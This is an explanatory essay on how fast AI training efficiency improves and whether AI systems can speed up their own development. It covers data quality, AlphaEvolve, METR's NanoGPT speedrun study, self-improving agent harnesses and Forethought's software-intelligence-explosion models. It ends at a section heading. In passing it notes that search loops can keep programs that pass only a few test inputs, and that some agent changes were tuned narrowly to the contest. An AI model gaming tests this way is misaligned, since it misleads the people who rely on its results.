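A developer can appear to make rapid algorithmic progress without inventing anything. Suppose a company adopts the new method in the example and increases its training compute 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend for notable models. Its efficiency would rise by a factor of 4.1^(1/3), or 60%, each year relative to the old method, but would stay constant relative to the new one.

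Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern with their own fitted curves. They considered a series of increasingly large models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only a few of the model's sub-networks. The series' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A long trend measured from a 2012 baseline therefore doesn't guarantee that next year's model will use compute more efficiently than this year's.

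### How far to trust the reconstruction

The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the figure could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a better exponent. Nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's rule, either.

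The evidence that scale matters is stronger than the evidence for the total gain. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain when the researchers varied the exponents, and the gap between transformers and LSTMs widened within the range they measured. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reached a similar view from separate experiments. Josephson's team found that three changes that work at any size gave a combined gain of 3.5 on a model with 165 million parameters. They estimated gains of 10 to 50 or more from changes that need a lot of compute, chiefly the transformer and its derivatives.

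The reconstruction may even understate the role of scale. It treats mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ widely, with one at 7-fold for 10²² operations and the other at 20-fold for 10²⁰.

### Better data

Better training data also reduces the compute a model needs, and Ho and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of better algorithms. Anson Ho reassessed the estimates, including his own, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which he wrote for the research institute Epoch AI in February 2026. He now thinks that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

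Ho finds it hard to explain this rate by algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold yearly gains would make it about a million times more efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks the explanation is some mixture of scale dependence and better data, and he credits the argument about data to the researcher Beren Millidge. Companies now filter their text heavily, spend billions of dollars on data, and train models on text written by other models.

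Such gains can look large in distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reproduces an existing ability with less compute, so a system that distils itself doesn't produce a more capable successor.

The Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, reports a more direct test. It paired published training recipes with public text datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. With 10¹⁹ operations, the newest dataset gave a 12-fold gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain.

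Those factors multiply to 44, but the newest recipe and data together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. As in the ablations, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains.

The 12-fold gain may not carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The figure also comes from performance on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, which filtered web text may happen to suit.

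Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that better data quality alone has raised efficiency 2- to 4-fold since GPT-2. He thinks much of the remaining gain came from using data better. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times and could have saved a lot of compute by collecting more text instead.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

Most of the estimates cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Others also cover some post-training, in which developers refine the model with feedback or practice problems.

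One of the most common methods is to track the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of ability, and measure how fast that record falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its headline figure this way, from a weighted average over many levels of ability. The method is fragile because each level has only a few record-setting models. For example, according to Ho, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that fivefold monthly gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

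*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of ability and compares models that share a training recipe, which helps separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger budgets. Its central estimate is a 6-fold efficiency gain per year, but the results for three model families range from no gain to 50-fold.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain |
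|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Pretraining with a fixed 10¹⁸ operations, excluding better data | 1.6 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Pretraining with a fixed 10¹⁹ operations, including better data | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining with growing budgets, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, from a statistical fit | 2.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining, from benchmark scores | 6 |
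| Epoch AI | All training, Ho's best guess | 10 |
| MIRI | Least compute used to match an earlier model | 60 |

The low figures come from experiments and extrapolations that track specific changes, and the high ones come from comparing released models. Released models benefit from distillation, post-training and private data, which the experiments leave out. But companies also aim their training at popular benchmarks, which inflates the measured gain. Comparing models from different companies also risks biasing the estimate, because a company with more compute may have better methods. Ho reports what he calls a "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" by Parker Whitfill, who argues that this bias could have made Ho's own 2024 growth rate as much as nine times too high.

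The cost of running a trained model has also fallen quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (*The Price of Progress*, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year from April 2024 to late 2025. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profit margins low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left an algorithmic gain of about 3-fold a year.

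The price of reaching a high score fell much faster than the price of reaching a low one. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running a typical new model on the same tests stayed level or rose, because developers spent the savings on larger models that reason for longer.

### Improving on a fixed stock of chips

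If an AI system had to improve itself without new chips, it would no longer get the efficiency gains that came automatically from growing compute budgets, which made up much of past progress. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimated that efficiency rose 155-fold for a constant 10¹⁸ operations. Gundlach spreads that gain over 2012 to 2023, which means efficiency doubled every 18 months. Forethought spreads it over 2017 to 2025 and gets a doubling time of 13 months. Both rates are much slower than Ho and colleagues' doubling time of eight months, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from a single change, the switch to transformers.

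But a fixed budget can still be large. If a company already trains with 10²⁴ operations and its AI system discovers the new method in the earlier example, the company gets the whole thousandfold gain at once. The gain would then stop growing, because it depends on scale and the budget is fixed. So on fixed hardware, this kind of progress would come in jumps when someone finds a new method, with little in between.

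The system would also have to recognise such a method from small tests. Suppose the new method becomes more efficient than the old one only above 10²² operations. It would need almost five times as much compute as the old method in a test with 10²⁰ operations, but only about a fifth as much in a full run with 10²⁴. Josephson argues that such discoveries therefore favour whoever has the most compute.

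He also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who thinks people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. The example partly supports Davidson. In tests with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, the new method's error would be 20%, 15% and 10% higher than the old one's. A careful researcher would notice that trend, and the new method's three runs would use only about 0.01% of the compute for the full run. But the researcher would still have to judge whether the trend will continue for another four orders of magnitude. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

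Past rates are also a weak guide to what a system might find on today's hardware. Forethought points out that each increase in compute may make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, and nobody could have discovered their value with less compute. Progress on a fixed but very large stock of chips could therefore be faster or slower than the historical rate.

There is some direct evidence of large efficiency gains without larger training runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Ho converts this difference to an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. He also notes that models became more capable in the year before his reassessment, although training compute grew little. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

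Data may be the easiest part of training for an AI system to improve. The Dwarkesh Podcast's researchers credit Ryan Greenblatt with observing that automated researchers could train small models on different selections of text and keep whatever works. But filtering a fixed supply of text brings limited gains, and a system that writes new training text for its successor has to use some of the same chips to do it.

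## Whether AI systems can find the gains themselves

Trying many variations and keeping whatever works is also how AI systems look for better code. The procedure is short:

1. A language model proposes a change to a program.
2. A computer runs the new version.
3. A test measures the result, such as the running time, and checks that the output is still correct.
4. The system keeps the change if it helped, and starts again from the best version so far.

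Google's search for the Lion optimiser used almost the same loop but made its changes at random. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so more of the changes it proposes are worth testing.

Each trial has to be cheap, because most proposals fail. The table below assumes that an AI chip rents for $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Trial | Chip time per trial | Trials for $10,000 |
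|---|---|---|
| Timing a short piece of code for 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 1.2 million |
| Training a very small language model in 85 seconds on eight chips | 11 minutes | about 18,000 |
| A training run of 10²² operations | about 7,000 hours | less than half of one |

The score also has to be reliable, because the loop keeps any change that scores well, even if the cause is luck or a fault in the test. If the test checks just a few inputs, a program that works only on those inputs will pass. A search that tries thousands of versions is quite likely to find such a program.

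### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A person marks the parts of a program that the system may change and supplies a function that scores the result. Two Gemini models, one fast and one slower but more capable, then propose edits. AlphaEvolve stores the best programs, along with others that add variety, and shows the models a selection of them as a starting point for the next edits.

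AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64, and Strassen's method, applied twice, uses 49. By June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas and two colleagues had worked out an equivalent method that avoids complex numbers. AlphaEvolve found its method by starting with an ordinary gradient-based search for such methods and rewriting parts of it, including the optimiser.

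The method saves only one multiplication in 49, but it also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers, so the saving compounds. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, it applies at six nested levels and removes about 12% of the multiplications. In practice, it has the same drawbacks as Strassen's method.

AlphaEvolve made a less elegant but more useful discovery when it sped up a kernel, a short program that carries out one operation on an AI chip. A kernel for multiplying large matrices has to cut them into tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tile size, and one important kernel ran 23% faster on average with it than with the rule Google's engineers had written. The new rule cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

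Amdahl's law explains the gap between 23% and 1%. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saves 1% of the whole training run, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the run's time. To speed up training substantially, a system would have to improve most of the other parts as well, or find a method that needs fewer training steps, which would save time on every part.

A 1% saving on a $100 million training run is still worth $1 million. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, it slightly sped up the training of its own successor, although Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and said the feedback took months.

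Later systems made the search more efficient. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released in September 2025, needed about 150 trials to beat the best known solution to a circle-packing problem, whereas AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands. TTT-Discover, from January 2026, trains the language model on the results of its own attempts while it works on a problem. Using an open model, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, it wrote GPU kernels that ran up to twice as fast as the best previous entries in a programming contest.

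### Anthropic's speedup test

AlphaEvolve's search ran inside a framework that people had designed, but Anthropic's test for new models leaves the agent to organise the work. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

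The improvement in under a year is real and very large, from 1.6 to 5.7 halvings of the running time. But a program can become 52 times faster only if it was at least 52 times slower than necessary, so the result partly measures how much waste the starting code contained. Wentworth's translation program, which one student made millions of times faster, contained far more waste.

The comparison with humans is also limited. Four to eight hours is a short time to work on unfamiliar code, and the test doesn't show how far a researcher would get in a month. The test measures running time, so a change that uses the chip better counts as much as one that needs fewer operations. Anthropic also chose the goal and the scoring method in advance. The test provides little evidence about whether Claude could decide which part of a real training run to work on, or whether its changes would still help on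 a model thousands of times larger.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A harder test is to give agents code that experts have already spent years improving, such as the code from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon. Contestants race to train a small language model on eight NVIDIA H100 chips until its error on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. They may change the design, the optimiser and almost anything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

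METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used the contest to compare what agents and people achieve for the same money. To work out the cost of the human work, it needed to know how long the records had taken. Two of the most successful contestants estimated that they had spent about 142 hours on six of their records, for a combined gain of 9.8%. METR also asked a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were about 37% too low on the six records METR could check, so METR scaled up all of the model's estimates.

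By this estimate, each recent 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The first 18 records cost only about $200 per 1%, because contestants were mostly copying known techniques into the code. The estimate excludes the research behind those techniques, and one contestant counted another 500 hours of thinking and talking about ideas over the year. Most of the recorded hours went to ideas that failed.

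METR then ran six AI models as agents, starting from the record of March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including on the chips. The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it reran the final versions they produced.

The cause is a familiar statistical trap. Suppose an agent tests 650 versions of a program, none of them really faster, and random variation changes each measurement by about 0.3%. The best of the 650 will probably look about 0.9% faster. In METR's runs, GPT-5.5 produced roughly that many versions. METR therefore repeated every promising result at least 40 times, and two models still had clear gains:

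| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed gain | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share of the gain that the contest's maintainer would accept | about 60% | about 50% |
| Break-even budget if 1% costs humans $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| Break-even budget if 1% costs humans $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Break-even budget if 1% costs humans $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The break-even budget, which METR calls the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which the agent and human contestants would achieve the same gain. The agent would achieve more than people only on smaller budgets. As the table shows, the break-even figure depends heavily on the cost of the human contestants' work, which nobody knows precisely.

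By METR's main estimate, Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3% after spending $3,300, and the rest of its budget raised that only to about 1.5%. People would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because 70% to 90% of their spending went on experiments, many of them probably unnecessary, while METR left out the humans' small chip bills. More importantly, though, the agents had nearly run out of improvements they could find, and cheaper experiments would not have changed that.

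The maintainer liked some of the agents' ideas. GPT-5.5 used its timing logs to find that the program was slow to load text, and rewrote that part. Opus 4.8 gave a larger share of training to the final stage, which uses longer passages, and this cut about 60 steps. The maintainer would have rejected other ideas as brittle. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating much of the network once the error was within about 0.001 of the target, which helps in this contest but probably not elsewhere. He described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models than people's contributions.

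### Why the starting code matters so much

Agents can speed up one training program 52-fold and another by 1%, more because the code differs than because the models do. People show the same contrast. A skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to make Anthropic's test code four times faster. On the speedrun, the same gain would take about 138 successive cuts of 1%, or about 2,200 hours of work at the recent rate of 16 hours per cut. The test code is quicker to improve because it still contains faults that an expert recognises at once.

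Known techniques account for much of this. METR had tried starting some agents from an older speedrun record of about five minutes, and found that the models remembered what contestants did next. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one of them. METR did not count these runs as evidence of discovery. An agent that can apply published improvements in an afternoon is still very useful to a company whose own code lacks them, but it can't improve on the best published method by remembering it.

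An agent's range of ideas then determines how long its progress lasts. METR compares research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches may clear them faster and more cheaply than a person, but running it again won't double the harvest. METR's starting record already included some changes found by AI, so other agents had already found some of the easier gains. METR saw a similar pattern in 2024 on seven AI research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored about twice as high as the agents.

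Those agents are now very old, and even Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have stronger successors. In Prime Intellect's optimiser contest, agents beat the best human entry by 2%, improving a well-optimised method further than people had. That is a better result than METR's, but it is still a small gain on a narrow task. Nothing published so far shows an agent independently finding a training method as valuable as Muon.

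### Agents that improve their own software

Agents can also apply the loop to themselves without training a new model, by changing their harness. A harness is the software around an agent's language model, including its instructions, tools and memory. Harnesses are recent, and most have been optimized far less than the speedrun code, so we should expect agents to find larger gains there.

AI systems do find gains themselves. *Self-Harness* (Hu, 2026) gave three language models a minimal harness and had each one study its own failures, propose small changes to it, and keep those that passed a set of tests. On programming tasks held back from the search, their success rates rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, from 23.8% to 38.1% and from 42.9% to 57.1%. The models needed no help from human engineers or a stronger model.

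Some of the improvement in such experiments comes from fitting the particular tasks. *RRSI* (Lee, 2026) limited how many changes a new version of its harness could combine and removed changes that were too small or too specific. Even so, the harness gained up to 14.1 points on the tasks it practised on and at most 4.7 points, about a third as much, on five other benchmarks. It was also simpler and used 30% fewer tokens than a harness that evolved without these limits.

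*SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) aimed directly at efficiency. Automated research loops tried changes to a harness called Pi in many environments and kept four, including a better way to shorten the record of what the agent has already done. On 51 tasks, the new version did about as well as Pi while handling 45% to 49% fewer tokens and costing about a third less to run. If the results hold for research work, the same money now buys about one and a half times as much of it. A company can apply this saving to its next search for improvements without waiting months for a new model.

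### Choosing what to try

In all of these cases, people chose the problem and how to score it. Anthropic reports an experiment from April 2026 that left more of the work to Claude. The problem was how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents designed all their own experiments, shared their findings, and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute.

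That is a striking result on a real research question, but it didn't carry over cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells. New training methods can also fail when applied to large models.

Anthropic also tried to measure judgement on problems that have no score. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

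Anthropic chose moments when the human was wrong, so these figures don't mean Mythos Preview has better judgement than its researchers. A fair test would include the moments when the researchers were right, which are far more common. The rise from 51% to 64% in about five months is more informative, although a Claude model might favour suggestions that resemble its own. Anthropic says large gaps remain in choosing goals, and that people are still better at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust.

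It argues that this may not slow progress much, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from trying things and fixing what breaks. That fits the long series of small speedrun records, but it fits less well with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that most of the gain in training efficiency came from the switch to the transformer. A system that made only small improvements would have missed that switch.

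### How much faster Anthropic is moving

Tests on single programs can't show how much AI speeds up a whole company. Anthropic's own figures give only rough evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll answered by 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

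Outside evaluators from METR then looked for the effect in Anthropic's models. From August to October 2026, a small team spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the central estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

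The uncertainty is considerable:

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across different methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The index also covers only well-specified tasks with answers a computer can check, which suit the propose-and-test loop best, so progress on vaguer work may have accelerated less.

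Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models are consistent with a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks the models that Anthropic used internally rule out that explanation. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

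METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the central estimate, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure, Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's contribution, and METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

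Readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR, redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the missing items. Those estimates would show how much of the acceleration came from more efficient training. Anthropic said the information could help other developers. That reason is plausible and implies that the company thinks it has methods worth copying, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

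METR has a reputation for careful work, and its staff had not expected to find much acceleration, so I would give its conclusion more weight than a company's account of itself.

 

### What a doubled pace implies for researchers

If AI has roughly doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. She is at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

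1. Progress comes from both larger training runs and more efficient methods. If each used to contribute half, and the growth of training runs hasn't changed, efficiency has to improve 3 times as fast to double the total. If efficiency used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute stays the same, the rate of discovery grows only as the square root of the work. The work therefore has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9.
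3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the factor has to be higher still, perhaps 10.

A factor of 10 here means each researcher does ten days' work in one, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Some Anthropic staff estimated factors as high as 12 in informal polls, but EconoTimes reports that METR gave the estimates little weight because people had answered without much thought.

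The calculation magnifies any error in the starting figure. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 and equal contributions in the first step, efficiency has to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and the work has to increase by a factor of about 3, which is less than the median answer in Anthropic's March poll.

AI systems can speed up researchers a lot even if agents gain only 1% on the speedrun. The speedrun agents worked alone on code with little waste left, while Anthropic's researchers choose the direction and hand over the programming, debugging and testing to AI systems, much of it on new code that nobody has optimised. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by themselves, although some researchers saw "signs of life". For now, the efficiency gains at Anthropic come from people and AI systems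 working together, and people supply most of the judgement about which gains to look for.

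## Whether the gains compound

AI systems already help researchers find better methods. If each gain in efficiency makes the next one quicker to find, AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. If the next gain is always much harder to find, AI will speed up progress only temporarily. Naam's model included the same two forces, but every AI in it started its research from scratch. Economists use a version in which research accumulates, and its outcome depends mainly on one number.

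### The feedback model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) introduces the model with a toy example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the two researchers need 3 months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress slows down.

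If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite.

The general version works in the same way. Write A for efficiency and R for all the research effort so far, in suitable units.

1. Efficiency grows as a power of cumulative effort, so A = Rʳ. The exponent r, the returns to software research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when R doubles once.
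2. Reaching efficiency A therefore takes a total effort of A^(1/r), and each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. AI does all the research on fixed chips, so the effort available per month is proportional to A. It is twice as large for each doubling as it was for the last.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

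If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next few go as follows:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in days | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | Ever slower progress |
| 1 | 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | Infinite efficiency after about 275 days |
| 2 | 0.71 | 30, 21, 15, 11, 8 | Infinite efficiency after about 102 days |

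Real efficiency can't become infinite, so r must eventually fall below 1. Progress can also be very fast when r is below 1 from the start. In the first row, software becomes 32 times more efficient in under ten months.

### Forethought's estimate of r

Researchers can estimate r from historical data by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in the number of people working on it. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on an Epoch AI study of image recognition, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) for each doubling of researchers. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems.

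Davidson and Tom Houlden then adjusted the figure of 1.4 for a world in which AI does all the research on fixed chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) sets out their steps:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
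| Post-training methods improve too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines, which make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile | 1.7 |
| Some of the easy ideas will be gone before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

They took 1.2 as the median and set the bounds at a third of that and three times that, or 0.4 and 3.6. They also gave a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, which follows from the bounds they chose, because about 60% of that range lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale.

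The data behind the starting figure are poor. Researchers at Epoch AI point out that counting papers or people in one field misses ideas that come from other fields. Language models, for example, use "residual connections", which came from work on image recognition. Staff counts for AI companies leave out academic research. Output data often give only an average rate of improvement, so anyone estimating r has to assume that the rate was steady. Several of Davidson and Houlden's adjustments are also guesses, and they warn readers about "garbage in, garbage out".

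### The first jump and what follows

Progress would also jump when AI took over the research. Davidson and Houlden imagined replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster, which is 900 times as much labour. They had several estimates of how much this would speed up software progress:

- Five AI researchers, asked directly, gave answers that imply a factor of about 10.
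- When the same researchers judged each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied about 28.
- A calculation based on how much researchers think they would slow down with less compute gave 21.
- A simple economic model gave 15.

Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the gains.

In their full model, researchers working at the same time also get in each other's way and share the same chips. In the median case, doubling the amount of AI labour raises the pace of progress by only 23%. Each doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, with p equal to 0.3. For r = 1.2, that is 97% as long, instead of 89% without p. The factor p does not affect whether progress accelerates, but it makes any acceleration much gentler.

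They also assumed that r declines steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits. With all their median values, the pace of progress would peak only about 15% to 30% above its level just after the first jump, depending on how many doublings are possible before the limit.

The initial jump therefore matters more than r in Forethought's central case. If software supplied half of recent AI progress and now moves eight times faster, it delivers four years of progress in one year without any further acceleration. Consistent with this, Davidson and Houlden gave, in their headline results, about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, but only about a 20% chance for more than ten years.

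### The compute bottleneck

New ideas need testing, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines this objection using a formula that economists apply to labour and machinery:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute for experiments, and L is the research labour, all measured relative to today. The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. α is the weight on compute, which Davidson sets to one-half. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because ρ, which determines how easily one input can replace the other, stays the same throughout.

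If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. When K is fixed at 1 and labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and only the compute term remains. For ρ = −0.2, the pace is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's. In Davidson's example, even an unlimited supply of "superintelligent God-like AIs" could speed up progress by at most about 30 times.

| AI labour compared with today | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
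|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

Economists' estimates for the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and Epoch AI has cited a figure for American manufacturing that corresponds to −0.4. A ceiling of six times today's pace would rule out a dramatic explosion. Progress might not reach that ceiling, and even if it did, it would gradually slow, because each doubling of efficiency needs more work as ideas get harder to find.

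Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. His best argument is that the economic estimates come from small changes in the ratio of workers to machinery, often about twofold, whereas an explosion would change that ratio by factors of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not better ones. In a survey for another project, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

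Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A sceptic could answer that the important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, which grow as fast as the compute budget. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell each year over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. That is a good reply, but the number of researchers and the total compute for smaller experiments were both rising quickly at the time, which could have hidden the effect of having fewer near-frontier experiments.

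AI researchers' guesses also suggest that compute matters less than Davidson's formula implies. In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, researchers thought a tenfold cut in compute would slow them by 40%, while the formula predicts 68% with ρ = 0 and equal weights.

Davidson is less convincing when he says that the bottleneck would hardly matter in the early stages. In the table, with 1,000 times today's labour, the pace at ρ = −0.2 is already only a third of what it would be at ρ = 0. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. He defined such an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year on existing hardware.

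Training runs cause another delay. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. When Davidson and Houlden included this change in the model, the main conclusions stayed the same.

### Two opposite estimates from the same data

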